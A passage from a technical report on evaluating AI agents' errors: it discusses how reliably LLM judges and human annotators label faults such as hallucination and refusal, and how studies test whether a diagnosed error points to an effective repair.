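Almost all of the 96% agreement comes from runs in which neither judge saw a problem. The judges agreed on one of the five runs that at least one of them flagged. The rate of invented sources is 5% by one judge's labels and 1% by the other's.

Such a kappa is also unstable. If the second judge had flagged one more of the five runs, raw agreement would have risen only one point, to 97%, but kappa would have risen to 0.56. Wu, Gao and Yang therefore treat the figures for rare faults as unreliable. A low kappa for a common fault, such as the modality shortcut, is stronger evidence that the fault is vaguely defined.

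### What changes when the agent gets a better tool

Wu, Gao and Yang also used the labels to compare agent runs with and without reverse image search, a tool that finds web pages showing a given picture. They changed nothing else. The table gives the effect of adding the tool, in percentage points, on runs that ended with an answer.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o |
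|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +16.5 | +18.9 | +4.8 | +13.9 |
| Modality shortcut | −10.1 | −6.5 | −0.3 | −23.2 |
| Over-retrieval laundering | −35.4 | −15.6 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Phantom grounding | +1.8 | +16.6 | −2.0 | +18.9 |
| Cross-modal contradiction | +9.1 | +8.3 | −2.0 | +13.5 |

With the tool, three models answered more accurately and ignored the image less often, but they more often cited pages that didn't support the answer or followed text that conflicted with the image. The researchers suggest that these models found more material about the image and then misused some of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained little because it often recognised the image without the tool.

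The rise in accuracy is the more reliable result because judges agree about correctness. The shift between types of error is harder to interpret. An unusually strict judge can still detect a change if it applies the same standard before and after. But one sign of a modality shortcut is that the agent makes no image-related tool call, so adding a tool that searches with the image may lower the number of shortcuts counted even if the agent ignores what the tool returns.

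### Testing judges on planted errors

When two judges disagree, kappa can't be used to tell which one is right. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) avoids this problem by planting errors and checking whether judges notice them. For each test, the researchers had a language model make one small edit to a research agent's run or report, introducing a specific fault such as a fabricated finding or a dropped search condition. Two annotators checked that the fault was present only in the edited version, marking edits as valid, invalid or ambiguous. Their kappa was 0.86.

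The result was 472 pairs. A judge scored the two versions in each pair separately and passed the test if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The best judges passed 45.7% of the tests on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on final reports.

A tie counts as a failure, so these figures don't mean that the judges did worse than a coin toss. Qwen3-32B passed none of the 140 reasoning tests, probably because it gave both versions the same score almost every time. When a judge rates a long run from 1 to 5, altering one sentence is unlikely to change the score.

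Some faults were much easier to detect than others. GPT-5.4 passed 90.9% of the tests in which the agent chose the wrong tool, though there were only 11. GPT-5.4 passed 37.0% of the tests in which the agent cited the wrong source or stated a fact absent from every source, and the best judge passed 51.9%. To detect this kind of fault, a judge has to compare a claim with everything the agent retrieved. The five-category scheme requires the same comparison before a judge can label an answer a hallucination.

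Judges did better when they scored single steps or passages. With a rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on reasoning rose from 24.1% to 55.4%, and on reports from 32.5% to 56.9%. But scoring whole runs or reports worked better for faults that require context, such as a report that drifts from its topic, so an evaluator may need both methods. *Time to REFLECT* tests only whether a fault lowers the score, so a judge could pass every test and still give the fault the wrong name.

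### Finding errors in long runs

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges could read the log of an agent's run and list each error with its category and the step where it occurred. Four annotators with experience in software debugging marked 841 errors in 148 runs, 118 from a research agent working on GAIA and 30 from a coding agent fixing bugs in SWE-Bench.

The strictest measure is joint accuracy, which *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines as the share of the judge's reported errors that match a human annotation in both category and location. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 18.3% on GAIA and 5.0% on SWE-Bench. On GAIA, 54.6% of its reported errors were at a step that the annotators had marked, and its category matched theirs for about a third of those.

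Part of the difficulty was the length of the logs, which averaged about 287,000 tokens for GAIA. Three of the eight models couldn't process the SWE-Bench logs at all. Newer methods do better. Sauron, introduced in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), examines a log through many small queries instead of reading it all at once. With GPT-5.6 Sol, its joint accuracy on GAIA was 19 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method with the same model, but it cost two to three times as much.

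Some of the remaining errors may be in the human labels. Deshpande and colleagues had reviewers check the labels on 63 of the runs, and the reviewers changed those on 5% to 6% of the steps. The researchers take this as high agreement. But the reviewers were checking existing labels, which isn't the same as labelling independently. Most steps also contained no error, so the figure could be low even if the reviewers often disagreed with the labels on the steps with errors. The label for invented statements was among those they changed most often.

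### Agreement with itself and with people

A judge can also be consistent but wrong. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify more than 3,600 failures by coding and database agents. When the judge labelled the failures again, the kappa between its two sets of labels was 0.928. This rules out random variation as a major problem, but the judge could still be making a systematic mistake. For example, a judge that always labels miscounts as hallucinations would give them the same wrong label both times.

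Trinh and colleagues compared the labels with human judgement by reviewing random samples, and revised the definitions until they found no systematic disagreements. They give no agreement figure for these checks. They tested another judge in the same benchmark more thoroughly. That judge decides whether an agent's question addresses information missing from the task. For comparison, two annotators independently labelled a separate set of questions. Of the questions the judge accepted, 97% were relevant according to the annotators, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

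An AI judge can agree with people much more often on one question than on another. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents. When a judge running on GPT-4o mini marked a run as successful, the experts agreed 61.5% of the time. When it marked a run as containing unnecessary actions with possible side effects, they agreed only 7.2% of the time. A newer or larger model isn't always a better judge. In the phone-agent tests for *iOSWorld* (2026), GPT-5.4 had the lowest agreement with people of any judge (kappa 0.51). It rejected 27 runs that people had accepted and accepted only one that they had rejected.

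People also disagree, which limits how closely any judge can match their labels. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), two annotators independently labelled runs with 17 kinds of error. They agreed on 86.8% of the yes-or-no decisions, with a kappa of 0.472. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a slightly higher average kappa with the two annotators, at 0.538. Its raw agreement was 91.5% with one and 84.5% with the other, so how reliable it appeared depended on which annotator it was compared with.

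Fabrication seems to be especially hard to agree on. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of agents, four experts labelled the same runs for four kinds of failure. They agreed least on whether an agent had fabricated a value, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.398. The LLM judge agreed with the experts' majority vote better than the experts agreed with each other, at 0.707. The researchers think this is because voting evens out differences in how strict the experts were.

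*Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents in industrial workflows, comes closest to addressing the boundary between hallucination and incorrect answer. Agreement (kappa) between the judge and human annotators was at least 0.595 for errors visible in one place, but at most 0.211 for errors that required following the reasoning across several steps. The researchers say that two qualified reviewers can legitimately disagree about whether a claim is a fabrication or a faulty inference. If so, removing the disagreement would require a more exact definition rather than a better judge.

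### Broad classes and fine ones

A defender of error labels could accept all this and reply that the broad classes are still stable. Two judges may disagree about whether "Japan" is a hallucination or an incorrect answer but agree that it is false. In an invented example, two judges label 100 failed answers, and each finds 33 hallucinations, 32 incorrect answers, 18 with missing information and 17 that are imprecise. They give the same label to 64 answers. The expected agreement is

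0.33² + 0.32² + 0.18² + 0.17² ≈ 0.27

which gives a kappa of about 0.51. Now suppose that 26 of the 36 disagreements are between hallucination and incorrect answer, or between missing information and imprecision. If the evaluator merges each of these pairs, leaving only "false" and "true but inadequate", the judges agree on 90 answers. The expected agreement rises to 0.65² + 0.35² ≈ 0.55, and kappa rises to about 0.78.

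In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three models from different developers labelled the actions in agents' runs. Their agreement on broad types of action, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.76 on one set of runs and 0.84 on another. They agreed less on finer types. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* also measures agreement between models when deriving its categories. Four LLM labellers test each draft list, and if their average kappa for the broad areas is below 0.75, the software proposes changes such as merging two categories.

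But models that agree with one another may still disagree with people. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and GPT-OSS-120B labelled the same 56 steps. Their labels overlapped more for broad groups than for fine ones, but kappa was still low for broad groups such as planning (0.22), reasoning (0.14) and grounding (0.11). A merged class such as "false" is easier to agree on because judges don't have to decide whether the agent invented a fact or misread a page, but the label then doesn't record which error occurred.

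Nobody has published a comparison of a judge's labels with people's labels for the five categories. An evaluator could make one by having at least three people independently label the same failed answers without seeing the judge's labels. The people and the judge would all need the same gathered text, since a judge with the full page can have good reason to reject a label that fits the critic's notes. The sample would also need enough examples of each category, because kappa means little for a fault that occurs only five times.

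Clear instructions and practice can greatly improve agreement between judges. The annotators for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) started with a kappa of about 0.3–0.4, mainly because they interpreted fine-grained failure types and borderline cases differently. The study later reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 between a person and an LLM reviewer for the names of the failures in its two sets of records.

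Publishing a table of the labels judges disagreed on would be more useful than a single kappa score. If most disagreements were between hallucination and incorrect answer, readers could still trust the combined count of false answers. If many were between imprecision and incorrect answer, readers would have reason to doubt even the broad classes.

The labellers should also have an "unclear" option, which the V-GEMS prompt lacks. Suppose a judge labels 30 of 100 failed answers as hallucinations and 15 as unclear. The evaluator could then report that between 30 and 45 were hallucinations by that judge's standard. Without the option, the judge would have to guess on those 15, and readers would see a single number without knowing how many labels were guesses.

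## Whether an error label shows what to repair

Developers collect error labels mainly to decide what to change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs each type of failure with a remedy, such as retries for tool errors, better prompts for reasoning errors, grounding in sources for hallucinations and hard limits for endless loops. Applied to the categories in this report, the same approach would pair refusals with backtracking, hallucinations with grounding, incorrect answers with closer reading and missing information with a checklist. Yu and colleagues likewise present their error types as a basis for design guidelines.

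The guide also warns that one visible failure often involves several types of error, as when a tool error leads to a reasoning error and then to a loop. Retrying the tool might prevent all three, while a limit on loops would only end the run sooner. If a label shows what to repair, the matching remedy should fix more of the labelled runs than other remedies do, and more than rerunning the agent does.

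### What each V-GEMS module contributed

V-GEMS has three modules that correspond loosely to the error categories. The stack of visited addresses should reduce refusals, the counter should prevent miscounts and incomplete lists, and the vision model should reduce misreadings. No module addresses imprecision. Wang and colleagues tested every combination of the three modules.

| Modules | Average score |
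|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Counter | 0.51 |
| Stack | 0.59 |
| Stack and counter | 0.59 |
| Vision | 0.62 |
| Vision and counter | 0.62 |
| Vision and stack | 0.64 |
| All three | 0.65 |

The three modules together added 0.15. (The paper puts the gain over WebWalker at 28.7%, although its rounded scores of 0.49 and 0.65 imply about 33%.)

How much a module adds depends on which others are already there. The stack adds 0.09 on its own but only 0.02 once the agent has vision. Wang and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It considers every order in which one could add the modules and averages each module's gain over those orders. They calculate it for each question type and domain, but the same formula works for the overall averages. For the stack, it gives

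1/3 × [0.09 + (0.08 + 0.02)/2 + 0.03] ≈ 0.057

The terms in the brackets are the stack's gain with no other module, its average gain with one other module, and its gain with both others. In thousandths, the values are about 57 for the stack, 87 for vision and 7 for the counter, and they add up to the full gain of 150. Because the paper rounds its scores to two decimals, each value could be off by up to 10, so the counter may have contributed nothing.

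The results by question type partly fit the idea that each module repairs a particular stage. Vision contributed most on single-source questions, where the agent has to read one page correctly, and the stack contributed most on easy multi-source questions, where it has to move between pages.

But the stack and vision modules also seem to fix some of the same failures. If they had fixed entirely different ones, together they should have added about 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21, but they added only 0.14. For example, an agent at a dead end can use the stack to go back, but with vision it might have noticed a better link and avoided the dead end. Either module could prevent the refusal, so the label alone doesn't show which one the agent needs.

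Wang and colleagues also compare the errors made by different versions of the agent. They write that the versions without the modules tended to refuse or give incorrect answers, that the stack turned many navigation failures into successes, and that the counter and selective vision reduced hallucinations. Missing-information errors persisted. They do not give the number of errors in each class.

The Shapley values can't confirm this account because they divide the gain in accuracy, and a module can raise accuracy by reducing any kind of error. A developer could count each type of error, such as refusals or hallucinations, in all eight versions and calculate Shapley values for each type. Those values would show, for instance, how much of the drop in refusals came from the stack and how much from vision.

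### Shares of errors and counts per question

Comparing only each error class's share of all errors before and after a repair can be misleading. In the following invented example, a developer gives an agent the ability to backtrack and tests the versions with and without it on the same 100 questions.

| Outcome | Before: questions | Before: share of errors | After: questions | After: share of errors |
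|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | – | 60 | – |
| Refusal | 25 | 50% | 5 | 12.5% |
| Hallucination | 10 | 20% | 12 | 30% |
| Incorrect answer | 8 | 16% | 12 | 30% |
| Missing information | 5 | 10% | 8 | 20% |
| Imprecision | 2 | 4% | 3 | 7.5% |

Backtracking prevents 20 refusals. Ten of those runs now end correctly, and the other ten fail at a later stage, two of them with a hallucination. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but hallucination's share of errors rises from 20% to 30%. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that backtracking made the agent much more likely to invent facts.

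Hallucinations' share of errors would have risen even without any new hallucinations. If all 20 runs had ended correctly, the same 10 hallucinations would have made up a third of the remaining 30 errors. Evaluators should therefore report the number of errors per question alongside each class's share.

After the change, the agent's hallucinations rose from 10 to 12, but the number of questions it answered also rose, from 75 to 95. It was therefore slightly less likely to hallucinate when it answered (12.6%, down from 13.3%), though its users would see more hallucinations overall.

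The quality of the extra answers depends on the remedy. On AssistantBench, answering from memory whenever the browsing agent gave no answer filled in most of the missing answers, but these added answers scored only about 25%. WebNavigator uses a map of each site, which is partly why most of its remaining failures happened after the agent had reached the right page.

### Repairing one stage at a time

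A developer can test a diagnosis more directly by repairing one stage of the agent and running the agent again with everything else unchanged. If the diagnosis is that the agent didn't find the evidence, the developer can supply the evidence and see whether the agent then answers correctly.

For the 830 questions in *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced a keyword-based search tool with a stronger one that compares meanings, let the agent open whole documents instead of seeing only the beginning, and finally gave the model all the marked evidence.

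| Model | Keyword search | Stronger search | Stronger search and whole documents | All evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 43.6% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 11.7% | 83.3% |

With keyword search, GPT-4.1 found only 16% of the marked evidence and Qwen3-32B found 3%, so most failures of both models would probably count as retrieval failures. But stronger search raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 21 percentage points and Qwen3-32B's by only 7. Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, though it could usually answer correctly when it had the evidence. Chen and colleagues conclude that its main weakness was in combining its reasoning with searches, which a better search tool doesn't repair.

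Supplying the evidence also shows which failures search can't explain. GPT-4.1 still missed 6.5% of the questions, though annotators confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer them. For Qwen3-32B, 50 of the remaining errors occurred because the evidence was too long for the model's input.

However, an agent given all the evidence no longer has to write queries, choose among results, ignore misleading documents or decide when to stop. The large gain in the last column therefore doesn't show which of these tasks had caused the most errors.

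*CoSearch* (2026) describes a narrower change. At each step, the software checks whether any retrieved documents contain the reference answer and moves those that do to the top of the results. The agent then continues from the reordered list, so its later queries can build on what it has read. This repairs only the ranking, since the agent must still write a query that finds the right document.

Another way to narrow down the cause of an error is to give the agent a different kind of correct information in each test. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) did this with an agent that answers questions from company data. When given all the correct evidence, the agent answered 97–99% of questions correctly, so it had little trouble interpreting the evidence. Giving it the correct plan or the correct intermediate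 answers usually helped more than telling it which data source to use. Many of its retrieval failures therefore seem to have started with a poor plan, or with a result the agent didn't carry over to the next step.

On other tasks, reading is the main problem. *DocScope* (2026) gave four models the right pages of long documents, then the right regions on those pages, and then the relevant facts. The facts produced the largest gain in accuracy for every model. Supplying the pages alone added 4.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.6 for Qwen3-VL-235B, a weaker open-weight model, so better page retrieval would have helped Qwen more.

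### Correcting a single step

Repairing a whole stage shows what limits an agent on average. To find out what went wrong in one run, researchers restore it to just before a suspected mistake, change that step and let the agent continue.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model identify a suspected mistake and write a correction to the agent's plan or instructions. The corrections turned 18% of failed AssistantBench runs and 28% of failed GAIA runs into successes. Testing the corrections confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the proposed explanations for the failures, depending on the task. A failed correction refutes an explanation only if the agent carried out the correction, and new instructions can't give an agent an ability it lacks, such as searching for text within a page.

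Ma and colleagues also found that any of several corrections could repair the same run. They reviewed 29 GAIA runs in which earlier researchers had marked a single decisive error, and considered 14 of those labels uncertain. In nine of the uncertain cases, the agent had tried several approaches, each with its own possible mistake. In one, it looked for a page by scrolling and then tried a calendar. Correcting either attempt might have repaired the run.

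A corrected run can also succeed by luck. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, therefore credit a correction only with the success it adds:

net gain = P(success with the corrected action) − P(success with the original action)

They estimate both probabilities by running the agent repeatedly from the same point. On a customer-service benchmark, the original action came from a failed run but led to success in half of the reruns, so a correction that also succeeded half the time would have been no improvement.

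Web agents can fail tasks they have already completed. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. They also found a case in which a rerun gave the accepted answer without fixing the original problem. The agent was asked what share of New Year's Eves in Chicago had snow from 2014 to 2023, and it couldn't find the weather records. On a rerun it still lacked them, but it correctly answered 30% based on general weather patterns.

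The comparison is fair only if the restored run matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should measure this match before using a replay to explain a failure. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved states didn't record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When they saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

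Saving an agent's state doesn't guarantee that its run can be reproduced on the live web, because the sites can behave differently during the replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run. Using a fixed collection of pages avoids this problem.

The right correction also depends on the agent that carries it out. Liao and Liang chose corrections for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using either its own reruns or those of the larger Qwen2.5-14B. In a text-based household game, corrections chosen with the larger model's reruns raised the small model's success rate by 25 percentage points less than those chosen with its own. This gap was smaller in a simulated online shop. The larger model often succeeded without help at points where the small one needed it, but this explained only part of the gap.

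Error labels can become outdated even when the same model is updated. After one round of training on successful corrections, Qwen2.5-7B no longer needed a correction at 73–82% of the points where it had needed one. Developers who reuse old labels after an update may try to fix problems the agent no longer has.

### Giving the diagnosis back to the agent

Developers can also tell the agent what went wrong and let it try again, instead of correcting a step themselves. *AgentDebug*, a 2026 workshop paper, sorts errors into failures of memory, reflection, planning, action and the surrounding system. Its software looks for the root cause of a failed run and gives the agent corrective feedback. This raised task success by 26% in relative terms across a household game, a simulated shop and GAIA. A gain of that size would take an agent from 40% to about 50%. But the software also has to find the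 right step and write useful advice, so the gain doesn't show how much classifying the error contributed.

*AgentDebugX*, a follow-up by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, investigates the cause of a failure in several rounds before rerunning the task. *AgentTether* (2026) uses a graph of the run to trace a failure back to an earlier decision.

Luan and colleagues tested the link between an error's label and its remedy most directly. Their judge checked for four symptoms: a violated constraint, repetition without progress, an unresolved technical problem, and a mismatch between the agent's plan and its actions. When it found one, the software returned to that point and gave the agent an instruction written for that symptom.

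| Study | Failed runs | Repaired without the diagnosis | Repaired with the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentTether* | 123 | 43% (plain rerun), 45% (self-reflection) | 60% |
| Luan and colleagues | 536 | 7% (plain rerun), 4% (self-reflection) | 20% |

In both studies, the diagnosis helped more than asking the agent to find its own mistakes. Luan and colleagues' result is especially strong because the plain reruns and self-reflection had up to three attempts and the diagnosis had one. The table also shows that a repair rate needs a control, because most of the gap between *AgentTether*'s 60% and Luan and colleagues' 20% was already there when the agents simply tried again.

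Luck can also repair some classes of error more often than others. In Luan and colleagues' study, plain reruns repaired 9.6% of the runs with a violated constraint and 4.3% of those with repetition. A remedy that repaired 10% of each would therefore have been barely better than a plain rerun for violated constraints, but more than twice as effective for repetition.

These results still don't show whether the label itself helps. When Luan and colleagues intervened at a random step instead of the suspicious one, they repaired only 3.7% of the runs. But the agent also received no advice based on a symptom, so either the choice of step or the advice could explain the difference. A better control would intervene at the same step with the wrong advice, such as telling an agent that is repeating itself how to fix a violated constraint. If that advice worked equally well, the developer would need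 to know where to intervene but not which label to assign.

Acting on a diagnosis can make an agent do worse. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested a policy that abandons a run at the step where an LLM judge locates the error and starts over with the remaining budget. With four judges, expected success fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. The judges often placed the error so late that little of the budget was left, or found no error in a failed run. The newest judges also reported errors in 8 of 10 successful runs, which the policy would have abandoned. Choosing the restart points using the agent's measured chances of success worked much better. Fresh runs from those points succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued.

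*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by the effect of acting on it. A model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action, the original agent continues from there, and the researchers compare the result with a placebo replay. The best of the 13 models scored too close together to rank reliably. One of the best models at diagnosing finished runs was the worst at intervening during a run, so developers who want live corrections need to test for them separately.

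Repairing one run also doesn't show that the agent will avoid the same mistake elsewhere. *ProbeAgent* (2026) uses the explanation of a failure to build new tasks in which the same error should occur if the explanation is right. Suppose an agent gives a workshop's deadline when the question asks for the conference's. An evaluator could ask it about other conferences whose websites list both dates. If it keeps giving the workshop's deadline, the weakness is recurring, and the developer can use the new questions to test a repair. If it answers them correctly, the original mistake may have been specific to that page or due to chance.
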